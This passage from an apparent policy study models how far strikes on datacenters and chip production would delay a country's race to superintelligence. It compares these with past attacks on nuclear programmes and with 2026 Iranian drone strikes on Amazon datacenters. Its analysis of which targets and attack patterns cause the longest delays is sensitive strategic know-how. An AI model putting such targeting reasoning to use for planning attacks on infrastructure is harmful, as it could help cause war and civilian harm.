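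Finally, the author removed compute from the forecast, ran the model again and compared when the country reached the target. The author varied the share of national compute destroyed, whether the attack continued over time, whether it also hit chip production, and whether the defender gave its surviving chips to one company.

### Results for each kind of attack

To illustrate the results with invented numbers, suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects to double the total every year. An attack on datacenters destroys 90 percent of the existing stock, while an attack on chip production prevents 90 percent of future additions. In the last row, the attacker also destroys 90 percent of any new compute the country still installs.

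| Attack | Compute just after | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Datacenters only | 10 | 110 | 310 |
| Chip production only | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Both | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Both, then continued destruction | 10 | 11 | 13 |

In the simulation, minimal strikes are attacks on only the largest datacenters or only chip production. Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of existing compute had very little effect on when the country reached superintelligence. As the table shows, the country already planned to buy 100 more units in the following year, so within twelve months it has more compute than before the attack. It remains 90 units short of its original plan, but that shortfall is 45 percent of the planned total after one year and less than a quarter after two.

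Attacking chip production caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacking datacenters did. In the table, the two minimal strikes both leave the country with 110 units after one year. After two years, it has 310 units if the strike hit only its datacenters, but 130 if it hit only its chip supply. Most of the compute that a fast-growing country will ever use does not exist yet, and an attack on production prevents much of it from being built.

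A medium strike, which hits both the chip factories and the existing chips, did not raise the peak delay much, but it remained useful closer to the end of the race. A country can finish its project with the chips it already has if only its factories are hit, but if it loses those chips too, it depends on new ones that are no longer arriving.

The greatest delays came from "maximal" strikes, in which the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of each month's additions, while chip production is also devastated. If only a tenth of the planned chips are made and only a tenth of those survive, compute grows by just 1 percent of the planned amount. Each further loss also slows research more than the last. If research speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute, as Parrack estimates, losing the first half of a country's chips slows its research by 29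 percent, and losing the second half removes the remaining 71 percent.

### The evidence arrives late

An early attack would have fewer targets and would do more damage to future growth. It would also come when a government knew least about whether the rival was heading for superintelligence. The author doubts that leaders would order such an extreme attack on so little evidence. By the time they had seen models powerful enough to convince them, the rival would have installed most of the chips it needed, and attacking its suppliers would achieve little.

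The time between convincing evidence and the end of the race could be short. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint in AI development, uses an AI Futures Project estimate that a laboratory at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If superintelligence followed soon after, a government that waited for the first milestone would have about six months before the final year of the race began.

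In the simulation, no attack in that final year caused a delay of more than three years. The paper's summary gives a broader range of one to five years, which is consistent with this because earlier attacks can cause longer delays. The three-year maximum matters more to a government that waits for proof before attacking. The broader range is a rough guide to kinetic sabotage in general, and an attack limited to datacenters could easily cause a delay of less than a year.

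Some governments might still consider three years worth having. In the worked example of preventive war, a government that expected victory to settle the contest permanently would accept a nuclear risk of up to about 12 percent. If each period in the example is a year and success secures only the present year and the next three, it would accept at most about 2 percent. Five further years would raise that to just under 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for attacking depends on the belief that one strike could end the race.

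The author also expects time gained by bombing to be worth less than the same time gained by agreement. The attack would convince the victim that its rival was a serious threat, so it would be less inclined to treat the attacker generously if it later won the race. The victim would probably also move its AI work into hardened sites under military control and concentrate on capabilities useful against the attacker. A government that attacked because it feared an uncontrollable AI could thus leave its rival working under greater pressure and with less outside scrutiny. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a laboratory at full speed uses half its compute to improve capabilities and only 5 percent for safety, and a country recovering from an air raid would have little reason to shift more of it to safety.

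### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

In peacetime, a country's chips are spread among many companies, which use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take most of the surviving chips and give them to the leading AI developer. In the simulation, the government transfers 90 percent of the surviving compute and 90 percent of any compute built later, and the developer uses all of what it receives for AI research.

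Suppose the leading company has 20 of a country's 100 units of compute. The simulation assumes that 37 percent of the company's compute normally serves customers, which leaves 12.6 units for research. If an attack destroys half the country's compute, the government can give the company 45 of the remaining 50 units, more than three times what its researchers had before. Even after a loss of 90 percent, the researchers would have 9 units, about 70 percent of what they had before the attack.

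In the simulation, this nearly cancelled the delay from a medium strike. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked. The author suggests that if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it might frighten Washington into concentrating its chips, which would speed up the project China wanted to stop.

In reality the transfer would be slower and less complete. The chips would be of different types and in scattered buildings, making it hard to use them together to train one large model. They would be more useful for running separate experiments and AI research assistants. Companies might resist losing their hardware, and the businesses that relied on it would suffer. A government could also do this only once, so a country that had already concentrated its compute would have less in reserve.

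China may be in that position. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Washington think tank CSIS predicts that China will pool its resources into clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the Americans. This would help China in the race, but an attack would then destroy more of its leading project's compute, and China would have fewer spare chips elsewhere to replace it. The United States has more of its compute spread among competing companies, so it could gain more by concentrating it after an attack.

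### Testing the assumptions

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the defender keeps racing and pays whatever it costs to stay on schedule. The paper acknowledges that an attack would scare off investors and insurers. If it halved purchases of new chips in the invented example, a country that had lost 90 percent of its compute would have 160 units after two years instead of 310. A government could replace the lost private money, but on the Carnegie Endowment's figures for this year, that could cost the United States up to about 2 percent of its economic output. The paper suggests a government might pay anyway, reasoning that anything a rival is willing to bomb must be important.

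The defender might also negotiate, as advocates of MAIM hope. The simulation cannot show how likely this is, because it assumes the defender will continue. Its results describe what a determined country could do after an attack, and a less determined one might be delayed much longer.

Another important assumption is how quickly algorithms improve. If AI automates AI research and progress accelerates, chips matter less each month. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automated a company's research. That is a tenfold gain every two months on average, so two months of progress at that rate would offset the loss of 90 percent of the company's chips. But the loss would also slow the research. By Parrack's square-root estimate, a company with a tenth of its former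 compute would work at about a third of its former speed, so it would need around six months to regain the effective compute it had before the attack.

If no such acceleration occurs, the defender would have to rely mainly on replacing its hardware, and attacks on chip production could cause longer delays than in the simulation. The simulation also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Some might help only developers with very large clusters, in which case a country that had just lost its largest clusters would benefit less.

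Two rough comparisons support the finding that a large loss of compute would set a country back by years rather than decades. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China, and that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. The present state of the race suggests an even smaller effect. Estimates by Dan Wang and Parrack put China's compute 86 to 89 percent below that of the United States, yet its models are no more than about nine months behind. China can learn from American models, which a leader recovering from an attack could not do to the same extent. But China's chip shortage has lasted for years, while the victim of a single strike on its datacenters would soon begin to recover.

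The author also assumes that China's share of the world's compute will fall from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of an attack, as the United States restricts legal chip imports, smuggling and rental of foreign datacenters. If those restrictions failed, China would have over 50 percent more compute than the simulation gives it. It would probably approach superintelligence sooner, and an attacker would have more to destroy. This would not change the basic result, because the simulation measures damage as a percentage of each country's compute.

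The attacks in the simulation hit only compute, so the developer keeps its staff, its models and everything it has learned. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which discusses destroying the datacenters of a country that breaks an agreement on AI, warns that the country could copy its models and algorithmic discoveries elsewhere just before the attack. It would then have a head start over everyone else in the race to rebuild. An attacker could try to prevent this by targeting other things the project needs, which might lengthen the delay but would make the attack look even more like general war.

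### Who could carry out such an attack

The author judges that such an attack would be enormously difficult for the United States and almost impossible for China. China would have to destroy many more targets, most of them across an ocean, with armed forces less able to fight far from home. Damaging the supply of American chips would also damage China's own supply, because Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia hardware that they import legally or smuggle. An American counterstrike of similar size would then leave China further behind than when it started.

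So the country with more reason to fear falling behind is also less able to attack. This may make a Chinese strike on American datacenters less likely, but it does less to rule out an American strike to preserve a monopoly on AGI, the motive that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely.

Disrupting chip production in Taiwan would require China to hit fewer and much closer targets than destroying datacenters across the United States would. But the simulation suggests that this would work only if China did it early, and that the United States could turn the attack to its advantage by concentrating its remaining chips. The attack would also mean war over Taiwan, or something close to it, whatever reason China gave.

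A nuclear power with no major AI projects of its own would face a different choice. The author suggests its leader might threaten both countries' projects early, while the country could still bargain from strength.

### Why a large strike could not look limited

The author argues that China would consider a kinetic strike only if its leaders were sure that the United States was on the verge of superintelligence. They would also have to believe that the United States would use it to overpower China, and that the risk of a world war or nuclear war was low enough to accept. That risk would be easiest to accept if a handful of strikes could gain several years. China could then describe the attack as limited and immediately offer to negotiate, which would make it harder for Washington to justify full-scale retaliation.

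The simulation largely rules out that option. By its conservative estimate, an effective attack would involve several dozen targets, including datacenters on the rival's mainland and parts of its chip supply, and each target might contain several buildings. The defender would see explosions across its territory and could not know that the attacker meant to stop at datacenters. A strike small enough to pass as limited would probably gain too little time to justify the risk. This reasoning applies to the upper rungs of the MAIM ladder. Cyberattacks or economic pressure might deter a rival at lower risk, but nobody has measured how well they would work.

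Continued destruction causes the longest delays but would be even harder to contain. The attacker would have to keep bombing a nuclear power as it rebuilt, which the author notes would make peace much harder to negotiate. If each month of the campaign carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance over three years would be about 30 percent.

A country that could not reach so many targets with conventional weapons might threaten to use nuclear ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the US government to prepare for this if it brings AGI development into a single national project. Any nuclear-armed adversary that believed the project was close to a decisive strategic advantage might threaten physical attacks, including nuclear strikes. Such a threat would spare China the difficulty of a conventional campaign, but it would work only if American leaders believed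 that China would risk its own destruction for a delay of perhaps three years.

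## Historical cases: attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision when a rival set out to build nuclear weapons. They often considered bombing the rival's facilities but usually held back. Almost all the attacks they made were on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and several delayed the rival's programme only a little.

### What predicts an attack

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found little sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. States accepted substantial consequences if they thought a rival's bomb would seriously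 threaten them.

A history of violent conflict with the target made a state more likely to see such a threat, as did an authoritarian government in the target state. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis from the 2010 journal version by Fuhrmann and Kreps, using the original data and code, and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether the list of cases is complete.

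The United States and China meet the first condition, since their armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The second condition suggests that an American attack on China is more likely than the reverse. In Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of individual cases, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although several democracies had also considered building a bomb.

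None of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which makes the finding about retaliation less alarming than it sounds. Fuhrmann's survey also shows that the United States held back from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. A statistical study from the Rising Powers Initiative suggests that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons, but drops sharply once it has them.

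Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941, most of them during wars that were already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), by Fuhrmann and Kreps, identifies only two in peacetime as of January 2012, both by Israel. Fuhrmann also describes at least ten pairs of states in which leaders or senior officials of one considered attacking the other's programme but no attack followed. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. The true number of such cases is probably higher, because abandoned plans can stay secret for decades.

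The table summarises the cases that bear most closely on AI.

| Target | Nuclear-armed? | Decision | Effect on the programme | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | US held back | None | None |
| Soviet Union, 1949–55 | Yes | US held back | None | None |
| China, 1963–64 | No | US held back | None | None |
| China, 1969 | Yes, a few weapons | Soviet Union hinted at attack, then held back | None | None, but China went on alert |
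| Iraq, 1981 | No | Israel bombed a reactor | Lost the reactor, expanded secret work | None at the time |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Israel bombed a reactor | Lost the reactor | None |
| Iran, about 2009–10 | No | Covert cyberattack (Stuxnet) | Disputed: almost nothing to about two years | Probably cyberattacks |
| Iran, 2025 | No | Israel and US bombed several sites | Early US estimates: a few months to two years | Missiles at Israel and a US base |
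| Iran, 2026 | No | Israel and US bombed again | Slowed, by an unknown amount | A regional war |

### The Soviet Union, before and after its first bomb

For four years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is the nearest precedent for a monopoly on AGI, and Burdette and Demelash consider a country with such a monopoly the most likely to attack. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study led by Karl Mueller, describes how American officials debated whether to use their nuclear advantage while it lasted. In September 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, said the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. Several air force generals wanted to strike any enemy preparing an atomic attack.

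President Truman rejected these proposals. The monopoly was weaker than most people knew. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945 and only 50 by July 1948, and in late 1946 it had 30 bombers that could carry them. In 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated that the planned atomic offensive would kill or injure 6 to 8 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

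American restraint in these years is fairly weak evidence against the idea that a state with a monopoly will attack to keep it. Fifty bombs could not have ended the contest permanently, and a government might decide differently if it believed its AGI could.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. RAND found no sign that calls for preventive war increased right after the test, but they returned when the Korean War began the next year. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly urged Americans to become the "first aggressor for peace". Truman reprimanded him, and the air force removed a general who had told a reporter he was ready to bomb the Soviet Union. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether an endless arms race might oblige the United States to start a war at the best available moment. The following year, a military study group proposed provoking a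 war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to be a real menace. The debate over preventive war continued for more than five years after the first Soviet test.

Eisenhower formally rejected preventive war in January 1955. A month later, a Pentagon study estimated that an American atomic offensive would kill 60 million people and still might not destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Officials also objected that nobody knew how the United States would occupy the Soviet Union afterwards, and that European allies feared the war would destroy them.

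RAND considers morality the main obstacle. Many policymakers thought an unprovoked attack would betray American principles, and in a 1954 poll fewer than 14 percent of Americans favoured going to war while their country was ahead. This objection might restrain a government less in a dispute over AI, because a raid on a remote datacenter would kill few people at first.

### American plans against China

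President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be more aggressive and harder to deter than the Soviet Union. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* uses declassified documents to reconstruct his administration's response. According to the National Security Archive (2001), Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations, and American officials talked with Taiwan about military action. Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons.

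Kennedy hoped that Moscow would share the risk and the blame for acting against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he asked his negotiator there, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military attack. Khrushchev showed no interest. Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) describes how a senior American official in this period raised the possibility of an "accidental" bombing, perhaps arranged with the Soviet Union.

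RAND's account of the military planning shows that the United States could not count on gaining much from an attack on China's nuclear programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called a conventional air attack feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons instead. Henry Rowan, a Pentagon official, thought that conventional bombing of two key installations might delay China by two to five years. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, replied that a single attack would not be enough, and that American intelligence could not be sure it had found all the production sites. In September 1964 the president's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They would still have considered a joint attack with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador seemed to assume that China would get the bomb.

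China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. RAND found no further talk of a preventive attack in the American policy debate after that, and within weeks officials were asking how much longer they could refuse to recognise the Chinese government. China went on to build a fairly small arsenal and did not use it to bully its neighbours, as some Americans had feared it would. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study had already concluded in October 1963 that a bomb would help China to deter attacks on its territory.

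### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

China needed that deterrent within five years. In March 1969, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and clashes elsewhere on the border continued into August. Fuhrmann's survey lists this crisis as one of the few in which a state seriously considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a country that already had nuclear weapons. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear facilities.

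China agreed to border talks but also prepared for war. In October it moved senior leaders out of Beijing and put its armed forces on alert. The Soviet Union did not attack.

China had only a few nuclear weapons that could reach Soviet territory, but Soviet planners could not have been sure of destroying them all, so fear of nuclear retaliation may have prevented an attack. Soviet leaders also had to consider the size of China's army and the risk of pushing China towards the United States. They may have threatened to attack mainly to make China negotiate.

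The crisis shows that even steps short of an attack can be dangerous. A country can believe it is only applying pressure while its rival expects bombs within days. China's alert was defensive, but forces on alert are more likely to fire by mistake, and the Soviet Union could have read the alert as preparation for a Chinese attack.

### Raids on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful research. Iranian aircraft had bombed it the year before and done only minor damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

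Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not hit back at the time. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona in return, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help. Ten years later, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at Dimona and missed.

Scholars still dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that it made foreign suppliers warier, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack spurred Iraq's effort. In her account, the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs, and before the raid Iraq was only drifting towards a weapons option. Afterwards Saddam committed himself to a secret programme with far more money and staff, which turned to enriching uranium. American bombers missed some of its sites in 1991 because the United States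 did not know they existed. A country whose datacenters were attacked could likewise move its AI work into hidden or hardened military sites.

Israel's second raid had a clearer result. In September 2007 it bombed an unfinished reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build at al Kibar. Israel had first asked the United States to do it. President George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but feared the reaction to bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide from inspectors what had stood there. It did not retaliate, and few governments condemned the raid. Israel did not officially admit to the raid for more than ten years, which made it less publicly humiliating for Syria not to retaliate.

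Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each relied on one main facility and that neither was about to build a bomb. The raids were easiest when the danger was still distant, which was also when the case for attacking was weakest. Strikes on AI chips had the same problem in the simulation.

### Sabotage and bombing in Iran

Iran's programme has come under every kind of attack on the MAIM ladder except nuclear attack. After the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, hit the Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges. American officials believed the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by up to two years, while sceptics found almost no lasting effect on how much uranium it enriched. Iran did not respond with military force, though hackers linked to it later disrupted American banks. Covert sabotage therefore carried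 much less risk of war than bombing, but the programme continued, and so did the motive for bombing it.

At least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programmes, according to Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists*. A Georgia Tech article on the same research reports that such attacks can delay a programme but are unlikely to destroy it, and may make the country want nuclear weapons more. A rival might similarly target leading AI researchers, seeing them as harder to replace than chips.

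In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. They also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had enough experts of its own to rebuild.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme despite doubts that bombing would work, and those doubts were right. Israel and Iran exchanged direct missile attacks in 2024, which created the history of violence that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found missing. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, at an American air base in Qatar. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the bombing had delayed the nuclear programme by a few months,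 while the Pentagon later said one to two years.

According to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), the United States and Israel started a new war eight months later, in late February 2026, with massive strikes on Iran, and Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June. The deal did not settle the conflict. By September, President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain, as reported in Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). During the war, Iran also struck datacenters in the Gulf.

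The latest assessments agree that the bombing did serious damage but differ on how much it achieved. In August, Jakes (2026) reported in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. Before the war, UN inspectors estimated that Iran's stockpile near Isfahan held about 970 pounds (440 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few more weeks of processing. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) also described badly damaged sites and a stockpile that might have survived, and experts told Ynet's Hebrew edition that Iran could still produce a bomb in less than a year. In November, Cohen (2026) quoted the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai in *The threat from Isfahan*,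 who said the strikes had caused a significant delay but had left Iran with the resources to rebuild.

Nobody outside Iran can properly measure how long the strikes delayed its nuclear programme, because they also disrupted inspections. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, reported that a year after the first strikes, Iran had still not told the International Atomic Energy Agency what had happened to the bombed sites or the uranium stored there. An attacker deciding whether to strike again may therefore know less about the programme than it did before its first attack.

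### How far the comparison applies to AI

Frontier datacenters are mostly private and civilian, but that may not protect them from attack. Israel bombed Osirak even though it was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq, during its war with Iran, repeatedly bombed a nuclear power station that West Germany had been helping Iran to build. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions specifically restricts attacks on nuclear plants, but no treaty gives datacenters similar specific protection.

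Private ownership could still make an attack more damaging to the attacker's own interests. A large datacenter may serve customers in dozens of countries, including the attacker's allies, and its loss would hurt them all. The attacker would also have to persuade those countries that a building full of commercial computers was a military danger. Bush thought the political backlash from bombing Syria would be too severe, even though he had evidence of a secret reactor.

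AI projects are easier to replace than the reactors Israel destroyed. Iraq and Syria had no second reactor and depended on foreign suppliers. A major AI power has many datacenters and can buy more chips, which is why attacks on datacenters alone gained so little time in the simulation. China is somewhat more like Iraq, because it still relies on foreign chips and its suppliers could refuse to replace any that were destroyed. But a finished AI model is even easier to save than Iran's several hundred kilograms of uranium, because its owner can copy it to another building.

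The analogy also fails because AI has no equivalent of a test explosion to show that a rival has succeeded. After China's test in 1964, American officials knew they were too late to prevent a Chinese bomb, and they stopped discussing an attack. With AI, a government might bomb a rival that had already built the system it feared, or go on considering an attack for years because nothing had clearly ended its opportunity. It might also have less time to think, since a lead in automated AI research might become alarming within one or two years, whereas American officials discussed China's programme for more than three years before the test.

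Many of the governments that considered attacks looked for a partner. The United States approached the Soviet Union about China, the Soviet Union approached the United States about South Africa, and India wanted to attack Pakistan's plant together with Israel. The partner's refusal often helped prevent the attack. If the United States or China wanted to stop the other's AI project, no third country of similar power could share the risk or make an attack less likely by refusing to join.

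The most important difference is that the target would already have nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran before those countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China have both had them for decades. RAND's study concludes that a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state would probably have to destroy all its nuclear weapons. An attack on datacenters would destroy none of them, so the attacker would have to rely on the victim's restraint.

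Fuhrmann's survey includes three cases in which a state or its officials considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival's programme but no attack followed: American proposals against the Soviet Union, Soviet threats against China, and Libya's plan against Israel. This record is encouraging but very short. Even if each case had carried a 50% chance of attack, there would have been a one in eight chance that none took place. The leaders involved also had less to fear in one respect, because a rival's first nuclear weapons could threaten their cities but could not disarm them. A government today may fear that a rival's AI will disarm it, which makes Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states accept serious consequences to stop a grave threat more worrying.

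A preventive raid on a nuclear power's datacenters would be hard to justify even by the standards of the strategist Colin Gray, who defends preventive attack as a legitimate but rare option. His *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007) accepts that intelligence will be imperfect and prefers a quick raid to an invasion, but it requires a high probability of military success and benefits that far outweigh the drawbacks. A raid on the datacenters could meet those conditions only if the attacker was confident that the victim would not use its nuclear weapons. The closest example in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona. Israel did not retaliate, but the missiles had come nowhere near the plant.

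## What states have done and said about attacking datacenters

Iran has attacked datacenters with military weapons, though not to stop a rival's AI. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran with strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states, as Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reported. On 1 March some of the drones hit datacenters belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

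### The strikes on Amazon

AWS said drones "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The company reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, wrote that the outages affected banking and payments. AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

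Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate groups of datacenters, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. This backup works well against accidents. If each zone had an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, two or more would fail on about three days in 10,000. But an attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same day. The Uptime Institute, which certifies datacenters, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

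Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon said it was the only one of the three sites that the drones did not hit directly. DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* reported that American forces use AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The military did not say whether the attacks affected its systems. Iran may therefore have hoped to disrupt AI that its enemy was already using in the war, which is a different aim from preventing a future lead in AI.

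Iran also threatened other datacenters in the region, and the attacks on Bahrain continued. On 24 March AWS confirmed that drone activity had disrupted its service there again, but it would not specify the location or any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, though Iran had an obvious reason to exaggerate its success.

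The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. In mid-September, *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline. A day later, AWS said it could not restart several of its sites (*Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, Geo News, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers lost data permanently.

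### What the strikes suggest about an attack on AI

Iran's strikes show that a government at war will treat commercial datacenters as targets, even when they belong to a company from a much stronger country. The strikes are poor evidence about whether a government would start a war by bombing a nuclear-armed rival's AI project. The UAE and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons. The United States does, but it was already bombing Iran, so its response to the datacenter strikes cannot be separated from the rest of its campaign.

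Most attacks on nuclear programmes also took place during existing wars. If a war over Taiwan led to strikes on datacenters, as Mueller thinks it could, the victim could not reliably tell whether fear of an AI lead was among the motives. It might assume the attacker meant to cripple it permanently.

Amazon's Gulf sites were still out of service after more than six months, whereas in the simulation of strikes on computing power, a determined country soon made up for the loss of its largest datacenters. But Amazon is a company deciding whether to spend money in a region where Iran might attack again, while the simulation assumes a government that will spend almost any amount to keep racing. The simulated country also recovers mostly by installing new chips elsewhere, much as Amazon moved its customers to other regions. The Gulf strikes suggest that repairing a bombed site takes a long time,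 but they don't show how quickly a major AI power could replace the lost capacity.

Investors' reactions could also slow recovery. In May 2025 the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt datacenter complex. OpenAI was to be its first tenant and eventually use a fifth of the capacity. The Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI still had not signed a lease. The attacks may have contributed to the delay, although OpenAI did not comment and such deals can stall for many reasons. If a few drone strikes can make a company hesitate over a project this large, a government might have to pay for most of the rebuilding after a much heavier attack.

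### Protecting datacenters

The cheapest protection is to keep copies elsewhere. AWS told customers to move their data out of the affected regions, and data with no copy elsewhere can be lost permanently, as some was. An AI developer could cheaply protect its finished models this way, but not the chips it needs for a large training run.

The UAE is considering putting datacenters underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A thick layer of rock or concrete would probably stop small drones, but it would be less likely to stop American bombs, which have already damaged buried nuclear sites in Iran. Underground datacenters would still need power lines and cooling equipment, which an attacker could hit without reaching the chips.

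Protecting datacenters from a regional enemy could also worry a larger rival. One defender of MAIM expects rivals to threaten large underground datacenters before they are finished. A government might bury its computers only to protect them from Iranian drones, but the United States and China could not easily tell this precaution from preparation for a bid for dominance, especially if they had seen each other discuss bombing datacenters.

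### The CNAS report and its headlines

An American discussion of this kind became public within six months of the Gulf strikes. *Superpowers and AGI*, written by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, appeared on 27 August. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers four situations: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to get it, only one has it, or both have it. Stokes warns that these may be hard to distinguish if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives. One of the report's nine recommendations is an exercise in which officials would work through what might lead the United States to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and how.

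Many readers learned of the report through headlines that went further:

| Source | What the headline or recommendation says |
|---|---|
| CNAS | Hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene |
| Futurism | It is time to consider military strikes |
| OECD incident monitor | A think tank proposes military strikes |
| TechRadar | Bomb Chinese datacenters |

Futurism's headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), is the closest to what Stokes recommended. Two other headlines turn the option into a proposal. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026) is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, with a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) is worded as an instruction. CNAS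 does not mention strikes in its own summary. It recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI, and it warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict.

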